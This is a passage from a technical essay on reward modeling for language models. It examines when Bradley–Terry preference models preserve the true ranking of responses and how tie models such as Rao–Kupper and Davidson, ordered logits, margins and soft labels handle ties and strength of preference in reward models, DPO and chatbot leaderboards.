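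$$\sum_j \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \sum_j F(r_i - r_j) \quad \text{for every response } i,$$

where each sum includes the response itself, which adds one half to both sides. The right side increases with the true score $r_i$, and the left side increases with the fitted score $s_i$. A response with a higher true score therefore has a larger total on the right, and only a higher fitted score can match it. The fitted order is the true order, whatever the shape of $F$.

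In the straight-line example from the first section, the fitted model predicted 72.5% and 87.5% for A's two comparisons instead of 70% and 90%. Both pairs add up to 160%, so the model got A's total right even though it got each comparison wrong. In a finite sample, the same equation makes the fitted scores follow the observed win totals. *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (Butler, 1997) describes this as a known result for round-robin tournaments without ties or home advantage.

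The conclusion also holds with unequal frequencies if a language model generates both responses in each pair independently. Some responses then appear more often than others, but every response to the prompt faces the same mix of opponents, so each term in the two sums carries the same weight on both sides. Many developers collect data this way, sampling two responses per prompt from one model. The argument also assumes that the network is flexible enough to give each response the score that fits it best.

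Glickman notes that under the logistic link, once the number of comparisons for each pair is known, win totals contain all the information in the data about the scores, and that Bühlmann and Huber proved in 1963 that no other linear model has this property. The proof, as Hamilton and colleagues present it, considers three results that form a cycle: A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Reversing all three leaves every win total unchanged. If the totals contain all the information about the scores, the likelihood must also stay the same, so the three log-odds around the cycle must add up to zero, which is the triangle condition for the logistic link.

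A related argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Among all sets of choice probabilities that reproduce the observed win totals, the Bradley–Terry probabilities have the largest entropy, so in a rough sense they assume the least beyond those totals. Hamilton and colleagues add that Luce, whose choice axiom leads to the same model, doubted that this entropy principle applied to choice.

### How uneven comparisons reverse the order

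The guarantee no longer holds when responses face different opponents. Suppose the true link is again linear, so each point of score gap adds 20 percentage points to the win probability. Response B is slightly better than response A, but judges never compare the two. They compare A with a weak response C, B only with a middling response D, and D with C.

| Comparison | True gap | Probability of choosing the first | Fitted Bradley–Terry gap |
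|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2.0 | 90% | 2.20 |
| B and D | 1.1 | 72% | 0.94 |
| D and C | 1.1 | 72% | 0.94 |
| B and A (never compared) | 0.2 | 54% | −0.31 |

The fitted model places A 2.20 above C and B only 1.89 above C, so it predicts that judges would choose B over A 42% of the time, when they would actually do so 54% of the time. More data would not correct this error, and it does not show up in the training loss because the model reproduces all three observed probabilities exactly. The error arises because the logistic link assigns a larger distance to one lopsided result than to two moderate results that together span the same true distance. This distortion affects all responses in the same way when they face the same opponents, but here it affects only A.

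Even a probit link, which is hard to distinguish from the logistic in most data, can cause a reversal. If the true link were probit, A were 2.0 above C and compared with it directly, and B were compared with C only through an item halfway between them, a logistic fit would wrongly rank B below A whenever B was between 2.0 and 2.23 above C.

Uneven opposition is common in practice. In a Swiss tournament, the usual format for large chess events, players with similar records meet each other. Butler simulated such tournaments and found that ranking players by points, with a standard tie-break, agreed well with ranking them by Bradley–Terry strength. The few disagreements came from differences in the strength of the opposition, which the Bradley–Terry fit corrects for, but this correction depends on the link function being correct. Preference data have a similar structure when a developer improves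 a model in rounds and compares each round's responses only with one another, or pairs one model's output with another's.

Balanced comparisons do not prevent ranking errors when some responses are harder to judge than others. In the earlier Thurstone example, C is much harder to judge than A and B. If C's score rises to 0.2 above B's, judges prefer C to B 52.5% of the time. But B beats A 92% of the time and C beats A only 76%, so B has the higher win total and the fitted model ranks it first.

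### Order consistency

Sun and colleagues make the order of responses the explicit goal of reward modeling. They ask that, for any two responses with true scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the learned scores $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ satisfy

$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0 .$$

This makes the learned reward a strictly increasing function of the true reward. That is enough for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest score.

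The true scores can't be observed, so Sun and colleagues use annotators' labels. They assume that an annotator picks the better response with a probability that increases with the score gap and never falls below one half. The logistic and probit links both satisfy this assumption. A model is order consistent to the extent that its predicted order agrees with the labels. If annotators are right more often than not on every pair, then with unlimited data the order that agrees with the most labels is the true order, so it can be found without knowing the link.

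Their formal guarantee for imperfect models is much weaker. It uses two error parameters, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and assumes that annotators are right with probability at least $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2 + 1 - 3\varepsilon} + \varepsilon$ on all but a share $\kappa$ of pairs. If the model also agrees with at least $1 - \delta\varepsilon$ of the labels, it orders at least $1 - 4\varepsilon - \kappa - \delta$ of pairs correctly. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, annotators must be right 97.3% of the time and the model must match 99.5% of their labels, yet the model is guaranteed to order only 70% of pairs correctly, minus the share $\kappa$. Even at the largest $\varepsilon$ the theorem allows, annotators must be right about 91% of the time. The InstructGPT labelers' agreement rate would imply that they are right about 84% of the time, if all pairs were equally difficult.

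If only the order of responses matters, the Bradley–Terry loss is one option among several. Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier instead. It splits each comparison into two examples, a winning response labeled 1 and a losing response labeled 0, and learns to predict the label from a single response. Its log-odds serve as the reward. The classifier estimates how likely a response is to beat a typical opponent, whereas Bradley–Terry estimates how likely it is to beat a specific one. Any off-the-shelf classification method works, including decision trees. However, because the classifier ignores which opponent each response faced, it cannot correct for some responses facing stronger opponents than others.

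To compare the two approaches, Sun and colleagues carried out more than 12,000 training runs. They varied the following:

- the language model that wrote the responses (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning)
- the dataset (Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collections)
- the way of choosing pairs (three methods)
- the quality of the labels (six levels, with 5% to 38% of labels wrong)
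- the number of labels (5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000)
- the reward model (a Bradley–Terry network, a classifier network and a classifier made of decision trees)
- the random seed (five)

The researchers treated existing reward models as the truth and used them instead of people to supply the labels. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the same "golden" models scored its picks.

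The classifiers generally outperformed Bradley–Terry, including at all four dataset sizes, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose. But Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

These results support the logistic link less than they may seem to. The simulated annotators chose the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true score gap and $\beta$ sets the label quality. The logistic link was therefore correct in every run, and the experiments did not test what happens when it is wrong. Best-of-N selection also uses only the order of the scores, so it could not have penalized a model for inaccurate probabilities. The runs do show that a method that discards the pairing can outperform the correctly specified model at finding good responses. This supports the claim that only order matters for best-of-N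 sampling, but it undercuts the claim that Bradley–Terry is the best way to learn the order from noisy labels.

In the same experiments, comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to wider score gaps, which make the annotator's task easier. In their Gaussian example, annotators are right 67.5% of the time when the scores of responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of $1/\beta$, and 77.8% when it is twice as large. The advantage of cross-prompt comparisons was greatest when the two responses to a prompt were close in quality, and randomly sampled pairs were about that close.

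Random pairing across prompts also gives all responses the same pool of opponents, which preserves their ranking even when the link function is wrong. This pairing may help less with human annotators, because a person would have to decide whether some career advice is better than an unrelated poem, while a simulated annotator only subtracts two scores.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues start from the training data and make no assumption about how annotators form impressions. A dataset of prompts, chosen responses and rejected responses determines a choice probability for each pair that occurs in it. These probabilities have a Bradley–Terry form if and only if there is a positive function $h$ such that, for each pair of responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$,

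$$\frac{P(x,\; y \text{ chosen},\; y' \text{ rejected})}{P(x,\; y' \text{ chosen},\; y \text{ rejected})} = \frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')} .$$

The score is then $\log h$. When judges compare every pair, this is the same as the triangle condition, because multiplying such ratios along a chain gives the ratio for its two ends.

One way of producing data satisfies the condition automatically. Suppose that, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from one distribution, $p_+$, and the rejected response comes independently from another, $p_-$. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry then holds exactly, with the score

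$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)} .$$

For example, suppose three responses appear as winners with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and as losers with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The odds of the first beating the second are $(0.6 \times 0.3)/(0.3 \times 0.2) = 3$, and the odds of the second beating the third are 5. The odds of the first beating the third are 15, which is the product of the other two odds, as the model requires.

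A developer can create such data deliberately by taking every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected response from a weak one. The logistic link is then correct by construction, but the reward only measures how characteristic a text is of the strong model. If the strong model uses bulleted lists more often than the weak one, the reward will favor them.

In human comparisons, the winner and loser are not drawn independently, because the annotator sees both responses and choosing the winner also determines the loser. These comparisons may still fit the Bradley–Terry model, but they must satisfy the condition on ratios without independence to guarantee it. By the theorem's converse, any choice probabilities with a Bradley–Terry form could also have come from some pair of independent distributions.

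The second theorem describes what happens when they do not. If annotators choose the first response in a pair with probability $p$ and the model predicts $\hat p$, the expected loss on that pair is

$$-p\log\hat p - (1-p)\log(1-\hat p) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the choice, which no model can reduce. Minimizing the average loss therefore means minimizing the average KL divergence between true and predicted choice probabilities. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss finds the closest Bradley–Terry model in this sense, and each pair counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the data.

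A small violation of the assumption has only a small effect on the average predictions, which supports keeping the model. In the straight-line example with equal comparisons, the best Bradley–Terry model has an average loss of 0.518, compared with 0.516 for a perfect model.

The weighting is also the theorem's main warning. In the same example, the fitted gap between A and C depends on which pairs the developer chose to collect:

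| Data collected | A over B, and B over C | A over C | Fitted gap, A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 70% | 90% | – |
| Neighboring pairs ten times as often | 70.5% | 85.1% | 1.74 |
| All pairs equally often | 72.5% | 87.5% | 1.94 |
| A against C ten times as often | 74.5% | 89.5% | 2.15 |

If the model were correct, all three datasets would lead to the same scores. When it is misspecified, the reward depends on the sampling scheme as well as the annotators' preferences, so two developers with identical annotators could learn different rewards.

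Finite data also limit how accurately score gaps can be estimated, and large gaps are the hardest to estimate even without misspecification. Sun and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry network with enough comparisons converges to the true score gaps if the logistic link is correct and the reward is a smooth function of the text's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text. Their error bound for a gap contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. This factor is 4 for an evenly matched pair and about 100 for a pair that splits 99 to 1. Pukdee and colleagues find that learning also depends on how well the comparisons connect the responses.

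Both theorems by Pukdee and colleagues concern only pairs that occur in the data. A pair that judges never compare has no weight in the average, so a model can be the closest possible fit and still be badly wrong about that pair, as with A and B in the four-response example. Such pairs arise routinely in reward modeling, because the language model being trained starts to write responses no annotator has seen.

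## The case for modeling ties and strength of preference

In the defense of the Bradley–Terry model, each annotation is a choice between two responses. Annotators can often also report that they have no preference or that one response is far better than the other, and a model with more than two outcomes can learn from these answers.

### What a binary label leaves out

Ties are common wherever an interface offers them. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that 20.4% of 1.37 million votes were ties on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard whose visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three arena datasets and found that the share was 30–40%.

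Developers of training data tend to remove ties or keep annotators from recording them. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, the Llama 3 team trained DPO only on pairs in which annotators had marked the chosen response as better or significantly better, and discarded pairs of similar responses. Annotation guidelines often rule out ties.

A forced choice can be nearly arbitrary. In an example from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, cited in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024), a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Ten reward models scored the two responses 0.0027 apart on average, but the dataset labels one as chosen and the other as rejected. The Bradley–Terry loss treats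 this pair exactly like one in which an annotator chose a correct answer over a false one.

### Two models of a tie

Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge cannot perceive very small differences. The judge's impression of the difference between A and B is the score gap $d = r_A - r_B$ plus logistic noise. If the impression lies between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, the judge declares a tie. This gives

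$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

and the remaining probability belongs to the tie. With $\nu = e^{\alpha}$, the tie probability is

$$P(A \sim B) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\nu e^{r_B})(e^{r_B}+\nu e^{r_A})}.$$

Davidson started in 1970 from Luce's choice axiom, which requires the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to equal $e^{r_A}/e^{r_B}$. The Rao–Kupper model violates this requirement. Davidson added the condition that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, so the three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

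$$\underbrace{e^{r_A}}_{A \text{ wins}} \;:\; \underbrace{\delta\, e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}}_{\text{tie}} \;:\; \underbrace{e^{r_B}}_{B \text{ wins}} .$$

Equally good responses tie with probability $\delta/(2+\delta)$.

Suppose equally good responses tie half the time, which requires $\alpha = \log 3$ (about 1.10) in the Rao–Kupper model and $\delta = 2$ in Davidson's. If A scores 2 higher than B, Rao–Kupper gives A a win probability of $\sigma(0.90)$ and B a win probability of $\sigma(-3.10)$. Davidson's model gives a win for A, a tie and a win for B probabilities in the ratio 7.39 to 5.44 to 1.

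| Score gap | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Rao–Kupper | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | Davidson | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 4 | Rao–Kupper | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Davidson | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

As the quality gap between two responses widens, the probability of a tie falls much more slowly under Davidson's model than under the other model. The two models predict the same tie rate only when the responses are equally good, so developers with enough votes can tell which model fits better.

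### Dropping ties, splitting them or forbidding them

Software for the Bradley–Terry model accepts only wins and losses. A developer can drop ties or count each one as half a win for each side, and the two choices give different scores. The table shows A's share of wins when the true score gap is 2 and, in brackets, the gap that a Bradley–Terry model would estimate from that share.

| Treatment of ties | Rao–Kupper is true | Davidson is true |
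|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 94.3% (2.80) | 88.1% (2.00) |
| Count half a win each | 83.4% (1.61) | 73.1% (1.00) |

Under Davidson's model, dropping ties does no harm. Firth and colleagues list this among its known properties: given that the outcome is not a tie, A wins with probability $\sigma(d)$, exactly as in Bradley–Terry. Under Rao–Kupper, the log-odds among the remaining votes are

$$\log\frac{1+\nu e^{d}}{1+\nu e^{-d}},$$

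which is not a straight line in $d$. Near a gap of zero it rises 1.5 times as fast as the gap when $\nu = 3$, and for large gaps it rises at the same rate as the gap but stays about 1.10 above it. The resulting link is not logistic, so it violates the triangle condition, though only slightly. If responses A, B and C are one point apart, the decisive votes favor A over B and B over C at 4.35 to 1. Bradley–Terry then implies 18.9 to 1 for A over C, or 95.0%, while the true odds are 16.5 to 1, or 94.3%.

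Half-wins flatten the curve under both models. For Rao–Kupper, Liu and colleagues derive the inferred gap as

$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-d}} .$$

The second term has the opposite sign to $d$, and its size is at most $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is 0.51 for $\nu = 3$. At that value of $\nu$, small gaps shrink by a quarter and large ones by about 0.5. Davidson's model shrinks large gaps much more, because the inferred gap grows only half as fast as the true one. When $\delta = 2$, the inferred gap is exactly $d/2$ for every $d$, so the link is still logistic and only the scale changes.

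The order of the responses is more reliable than the distances between them. Firth and colleagues note that, in a balanced tournament, Davidson's model gives the same ranking for any value of $\delta$, and that this ranking matches a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie.

Most preference datasets have no ties because annotators had to choose. Liu and colleagues assume that an annotator who would have declared a tie picks either response with equal probability. Under this assumption, the win probabilities are the same as if each tie counted as half a win for each response, and every ordinary reward model understates the gaps between responses.

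This conclusion depends entirely on the coin-flip assumption. In Rao and Kupper's account, the annotator still has an impression when it lies below the threshold. If annotators forced to choose follow that impression, they pick A whenever it is positive, which happens with probability $\sigma(d)$. The data then obey Bradley–Terry exactly, and the missing tie button causes no bias. For a gap of 2, annotators would choose A 88.1% of the time if they follow their impression and 83.4% if they flip a coin.

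An experiment with an AI judge suggests that apparent ties can hide a real preference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared GPT-5's separate scores for responses, on a scale of 0 to 100, with its direct comparisons of the same responses. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were equal although the reference standard favored one response. The direct comparison named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, whereas a coin flip would be right half the time. Human annotators may behave differently.

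### Reward models and DPO with ties

A tie model changes what a tied pair does during training. Under Rao–Kupper, the loss for a tie is, apart from a constant,

$$-\log\sigma(d-\alpha) - \log\sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

which is smallest at $d = 0$ and rises in both directions. A tie therefore pulls the two scores together. Ordinary DPO can only push the recorded winner up and the recorded loser down.

Liu and colleagues had no human-labeled ties, which they call their main limitation, so they trained with the Rao–Kupper loss on ties labeled by language models. Llama3-70b labeled 847 of the more than 160,000 response pairs in the Anthropic dataset as equally good, and Qwen2-72b labeled 3,553. Because so few ties would have had little effect, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on mixtures with increasing shares of ties. The win rate of the Rao–Kupper version against ordinary DPO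 rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when every training pair was a tie. In that case, ordinary DPO learned only from arbitrary winners, so the comparison shows the harm of false labels more than the merit of the tie model.

They also proposed a correction for datasets without ties, based on their formula for the inferred gap. With $\nu = 5$, the correction raised a very small model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 53.3% to 60.4%. Pythia-2.8B trained with the correction beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen.

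The reason for these gains is unclear, because the correction as described seems to work in the wrong direction. If binary data shrink a true gap of 2 to 1.61, a corrected loss should apply this shrinkage to the model's gap before comparing it with the data, so that the model can learn 2. The algorithm instead treats the model's gap as already shrunk and puts the larger, restored value into the loss. With unlimited data and $\nu = 3$, the model's own gap would settle at 1.28. The smaller gaps may have helped by keeping the policy closer to the reference model.

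*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* reports a more informative test, although its ties were also artificial. For Chinese-to-English translation, the researchers sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair, recording the slightly better one as the winner. For summarization, they trained a DPO model on all the data, then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie, which made about 15% of the pairs ties.

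They trained ordinary DPO with and without the tied pairs, along with two variants that replace the logistic formula with either the Rao–Kupper or the Davidson formula. Both variants give two equally good responses a 50% chance of tying. The translation columns show each method's best BLEURT score and the smallest KL divergence from the reference model at which the method reached it. These columns omit one run that scored highly by producing long, repetitive translations. The last column shows the share of 256 comparisons in which a reward model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one.

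| Method | Best BLEURT | KL divergence | Summary win rate, $\beta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | – |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 | 58.6% |
| Rao–Kupper DPO, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% |
| Davidson DPO, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 | 68.8% |

Adding tied pairs to the training data lowered the performance of ordinary DPO, which supports the usual practice of discarding ties. With either tie model, the policy translated as well as one trained only on pairs with a clear preference, and it moved less than half as far from the reference model.

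Training on ties also reduced spurious preferences. On held-out tied translations with $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gaps had a standard deviation of 13.2 for the policy trained only on clear pairs and 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper variant. A gap of 13.2 implies near certainty about which of two similar translations is better. Classifying pairs as wins or ties by their reward gaps identified 33% of the ties with the policy trained on clear pairs and 72% with the Rao–Kupper variant.

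These results do not show that the logistic link was the problem. When $\delta = 2$, as in this experiment, Davidson's formula factors into

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d/2)^2, \qquad P(A \sim B) = 2\,\sigma(d/2)\,\sigma(-d/2), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d/2)^2 .$$

These are the probabilities for two independent Bradley–Terry judges who each perceive half the gap, with a tie whenever they disagree. Taking logarithms shows that the loss is, up to a constant, twice the ordinary DPO loss with $\beta$ cut in half and each tie counted as half a win for each response. The Davidson variant therefore has the same link as DPO, and its advantage over DPO on the same pairs came from knowing which pairs were ties and from the change in $\beta$. The Rao–Kupper variant does have a different link, and it performed about equally well.

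### Ties on chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena has counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Ameli and colleagues compared this method with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson tie models on votes for 129 chatbots. The Rao–Kupper model fitted slightly better than Davidson's with the same number of parameters; its average loss per vote was 1.0095, against 1.0100. Over the whole dataset, this difference adds up to roughly 700 units of log-likelihood, which would be overwhelming evidence for the Rao–Kupper model if the votes were independent and one of the two models were true.

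Neither model predicted the number of ties for individual pairs of chatbots well. Both assume that the probability of a tie depends only on the score gap, through a single threshold shared by all pairs. Ameli and colleagues therefore let the threshold vary, with

$$\alpha_{ij} = g_i\cdot\phi_j + g_j\cdot\phi_i$$

for chatbots $i$ and $j$. The vectors $\phi$ are fixed in advance, and the model learns a vector $g$ for each chatbot. The length of these vectors, called the number of factors, determines how freely the threshold can vary. For the Rao–Kupper version, the errors in the predicted number of ties per pair were as follows.

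| Factors | Parameters | Error on the fitted votes | Error on held-out votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one shared threshold) | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| 10 | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| 20 | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 |

The held-out errors come from a separate run that fitted the model to 90% of the votes and predicted the rest. With 10 factors, the model halved the held-out error, so tie rates depend on which chatbots are compared. With 20 factors, nearly all of the improvement disappeared, a clear sign of overfitting.

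Even the version with 10 factors improved only some of the predictions. The error in the table gives more weight to pairs with many votes. The average KL divergence between observed and predicted outcomes, which counts every pair of chatbots equally, stayed at about 0.032. The improvement was therefore probably concentrated in the pairs that visitors compared most often. The highest-ranked chatbots kept stable positions under all the models, so the treatment of ties matters more for predicting votes than for determining which chatbots rank highest.

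### What annotators mean by a tie

In both tie models, a tie is evidence that two scores are close. Tang and colleagues question this for leaderboards. They went through about 160,000 arena votes in chronological order, predicted each one from the current ratings, and then updated the ratings. Skipping the updates after ties improved prediction accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the rating system, even though tied votes still had to be predicted. Skipping the updates for the same number of randomly chosen votes made no difference.

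Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and objectivity of the prompts in 3,000 votes. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The difference between the two chatbots' ratings hardly mattered. Ties became rarer, by 4% to 11%, only among the 10% of votes with the largest differences. They conclude that a tie usually reflects the prompt and not that the chatbots are equally good.

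Neither finding rules out a tie model. Under Davidson's model, dropping ties preserves the correct logistic curve, while counting them as half-wins flattens it, so skipping ties should improve the ratings. The models also predict only a weak relation between ties and rating differences. Leaderboards use a scale on which 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. If equal chatbots tie in a third of their comparisons, a difference of 100 points should make ties 3% rarer under Davidson's model and 7% rarer under Rao–Kupper. For 200 points, the figures are 10% and 25%. The observed decline is compatible with Davidson's model unless differences well above 200 points were common.

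*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a much stronger relation, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate for well-sampled pairs and the estimated margin of victory. The median tie rate rose to 21.1% among the closest pairs. The two results are compatible because averaging over many votes removes the randomness of individual votes, so a small change in tie rates can produce a strong correlation.

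The distinction between a prompt effect and a quality effect also matters less for reward modeling than for ranking chatbots on a leaderboard. If two chatbots both give the capital of France correctly, the tie is little help in judging which chatbot is better in general, but it is evidence that the two responses deserve similar scores, which is all a reward model needs to learn from the pair.

Other meanings of a tie would mislead a reward model, and annotation projects define ties in incompatible ways:

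- For *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose "Tie" for equally good responses or a separate label for pairs that were both bad or impossible to judge.
- The guidelines for *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) allowed a tie when both responses were similarly strong or weak, or when their advantages canceled out. They told annotators not to use a tie to express uncertainty when one response had a clear advantage.
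- The researchers behind *SIPO* (2025), a method for training image generators, recorded a tie when a group of four annotators was evenly split, so a tie could stand for two firm and opposite opinions.

Only the first two definitions describe near-equal quality. An evenly split group fits Davidson's description of two judges who disagree, but it is no evidence that any individual judge found the images similar.

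A tie can also be a mistake. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a paper on AI judges, separates ties between equivalent answers from ties where human annotators agree that one answer is better, and calls the second kind resolution loss. Training on such ties would teach a reward model to ignore real differences. A tie from an inattentive annotator would have the same effect.

### Grades as intervals

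Some annotators can do more than declare a tie. They can mark a response as slightly or much better. The ordered logit model extends Rao and Kupper's idea to any number of grades. The annotator's impression is again the score gap plus logistic noise, and thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \dots < \tau_{K-1}$ divide the possible impressions into $K$ intervals, one for each grade. Grade $k$ has probability

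$$P(k) = \sigma(\tau_k - d) - \sigma(\tau_{k-1} - d),$$

with $\tau_0 = -\infty$ and $\tau_K = \infty$. Training minimizes $-\log P(k)$ for the recorded grades and can learn the thresholds together with the scores. With three grades and thresholds at $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, this is the Rao–Kupper model.

If there are five grades with thresholds at −3, −1.1, 1.1 and 3, and A scores 2 points above B, the annotator has a 27% chance of marking A as much better, 44% of marking A as slightly better, 25% of marking a tie, 4% of marking B as slightly better and 1% of marking B as much better.

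The extra grades help most when one response is much better than the other. Fisher information measures how precisely one judgment determines the score gap. A binary choice with probability $p$ provides $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for equal responses but only 0.045 for a gap of 3. A five-grade judgment with known thresholds provides 0.29 and 0.27 respectively, so it is worth about six binary choices at a gap of 3 but only slightly more than one when the responses are equal. No scale can provide more than one third, the information in the impression itself.

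These figures assume logistic noise. Grades do not remove that assumption, but they make it easier to check. For a single pair, a score gap can match any binary choice probability. But five grades give four free proportions per pair, and the model has to fit all four with one score gap and thresholds shared across pairs.

The model also assumes that strong preferences and consistent choices go together. If two responses are identical except for a typo in one, nearly all annotators would prefer the clean version, and nearly all would call it only slightly better. For 99% of forced choices to favor the clean version, the score gap must be 4.6. With the thresholds above, the model then predicts that 83% of annotators will call the clean version much better. The noise for this pair is unusually small, which an ordered logit with a single noise scale cannot represent any better than Bradley–Terry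 can.

### Margins, soft labels and ratings

The developers of Meta's Llama 2 used grades in a simpler way. They kept the logistic loss and subtracted a margin that depended on the annotator's grade. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, write losses of this type as

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big),$$

where $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. With a margin of 3, the model needs a score gap 3 points wider to bring the loss down to the level it would have had without a margin.

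For a fixed margin, this is the Rao–Kupper loss for decisive votes, with $m = \alpha$, but in the Rao–Kupper model ties account for the rest of the probability. Without ties, the two outcomes have probabilities $\sigma(d-m)$ and $\sigma(-d-m)$, which add up to only 50% for equal responses when $m = \log 3$. This shortfall affects the learned scores. If 70% of annotators find A slightly better, 30% find B slightly better, and the margin for this grade is 1, the loss is smallest at a gap of 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% preference for A under the logistic function. Without the margin, the gap would be 0.85 and the predicted preference 70%.

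Margins that vary with the grade also produce outcome probabilities that do not add up to 1. Under the ordered logit, $\sigma(d-m)$ is the probability of a grade at least as strong as the one with threshold $m$, so the value for "slightly better" includes the probability of "much better". The ordered logit subtracts the probability of stronger grades to get the probability of "slightly better" alone, but the margin loss does not. With margins of 0, 1 and 3 for three degrees of preference in either direction, the probabilities of the six outcomes add up to 1.63 when the two responses have equal rewards and 2.40 when their rewards differ by 3.

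The margin loss keeps falling as the reward gap between two responses grows, even when the annotator marked one as only slightly better. Under an ordered logit with thresholds at 1.1 and 3, that grade is most probable at a gap of 2.05 and becomes less probable as the gap grows further, so its loss rises beyond that point.

Soft labels avoid unlimited growth. The developer converts each grade into a probability $q$ and minimizes

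$$-q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest when $d$ equals the log-odds of $q$. If "slightly better" becomes 70% and "much better" becomes 95%, the target gaps are 0.85 and 2.94. This is a proper use of the Bradley–Terry model if 70% of annotators would choose a response that one of them calls slightly better. The typo example shows how far that can be from the truth. Developers also use soft labels to restrain overconfident reward models, a separate purpose that does not require grades.

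If annotators rate responses individually, a developer can model strength of preference even more directly by fitting the score gap $d$ to the rating gap. For responses A and B with ratings $s_A$ and $s_B$, the loss is $(d - c(s_A - s_B))^2$, where $c$ converts rating points into score units. For DPO, $d$ is the difference between the two log-ratios multiplied by $\beta$. Unlike the ordinary loss, this one has a finite target even if every annotator prefers A. But the method assumes that a step from 1 to 2 on the scale means as much as a step from 4 to 5, for every annotator and every prompt.

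| Method | What the grade or rating means |
|---|---|
| Ordered logit | The interval that contains the annotator's impression of the difference |
| Margin loss | An amount by which the score gap should exceed zero, with no upper limit |
| Soft labels | The share of judgments that would favor the chosen response |
| Regression on ratings | The score gap itself, in equal units |

A model can also treat ratings as ordered, without assuming equal steps between them, by predicting the probability of each rating for each response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* takes this approach. Suppose response A would receive ratings of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and response B with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. If the ratings are independent, A is rated higher 51% of the time, B is rated higher 16% of the time, and they tie 33% of the time. The predicted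 probabilities therefore account for ties and strength of preference without a threshold.

This approach is also more flexible than a single score with a fixed link because it can represent cyclic preferences. Suppose one response receives ratings of 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, a second 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five cases out of nine. However, the reward that a policy maximizes must still be a single number, and averaging the ratings to get one removes the cycle.

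### Comparing one preference with another

Numbers are not the only way to express strength. Chittepu and colleagues ask the annotator to look at two preferences, A over B and C over D, and to say which is the stronger one. The two pairs may answer different prompts. If the preference for A over B is stronger, the method uses the current gap between C and D as the margin for A and B:

$$-\log\sigma\big((r_A - r_B) - \mathrm{sg}[\,r_C - r_D\,]\big).$$

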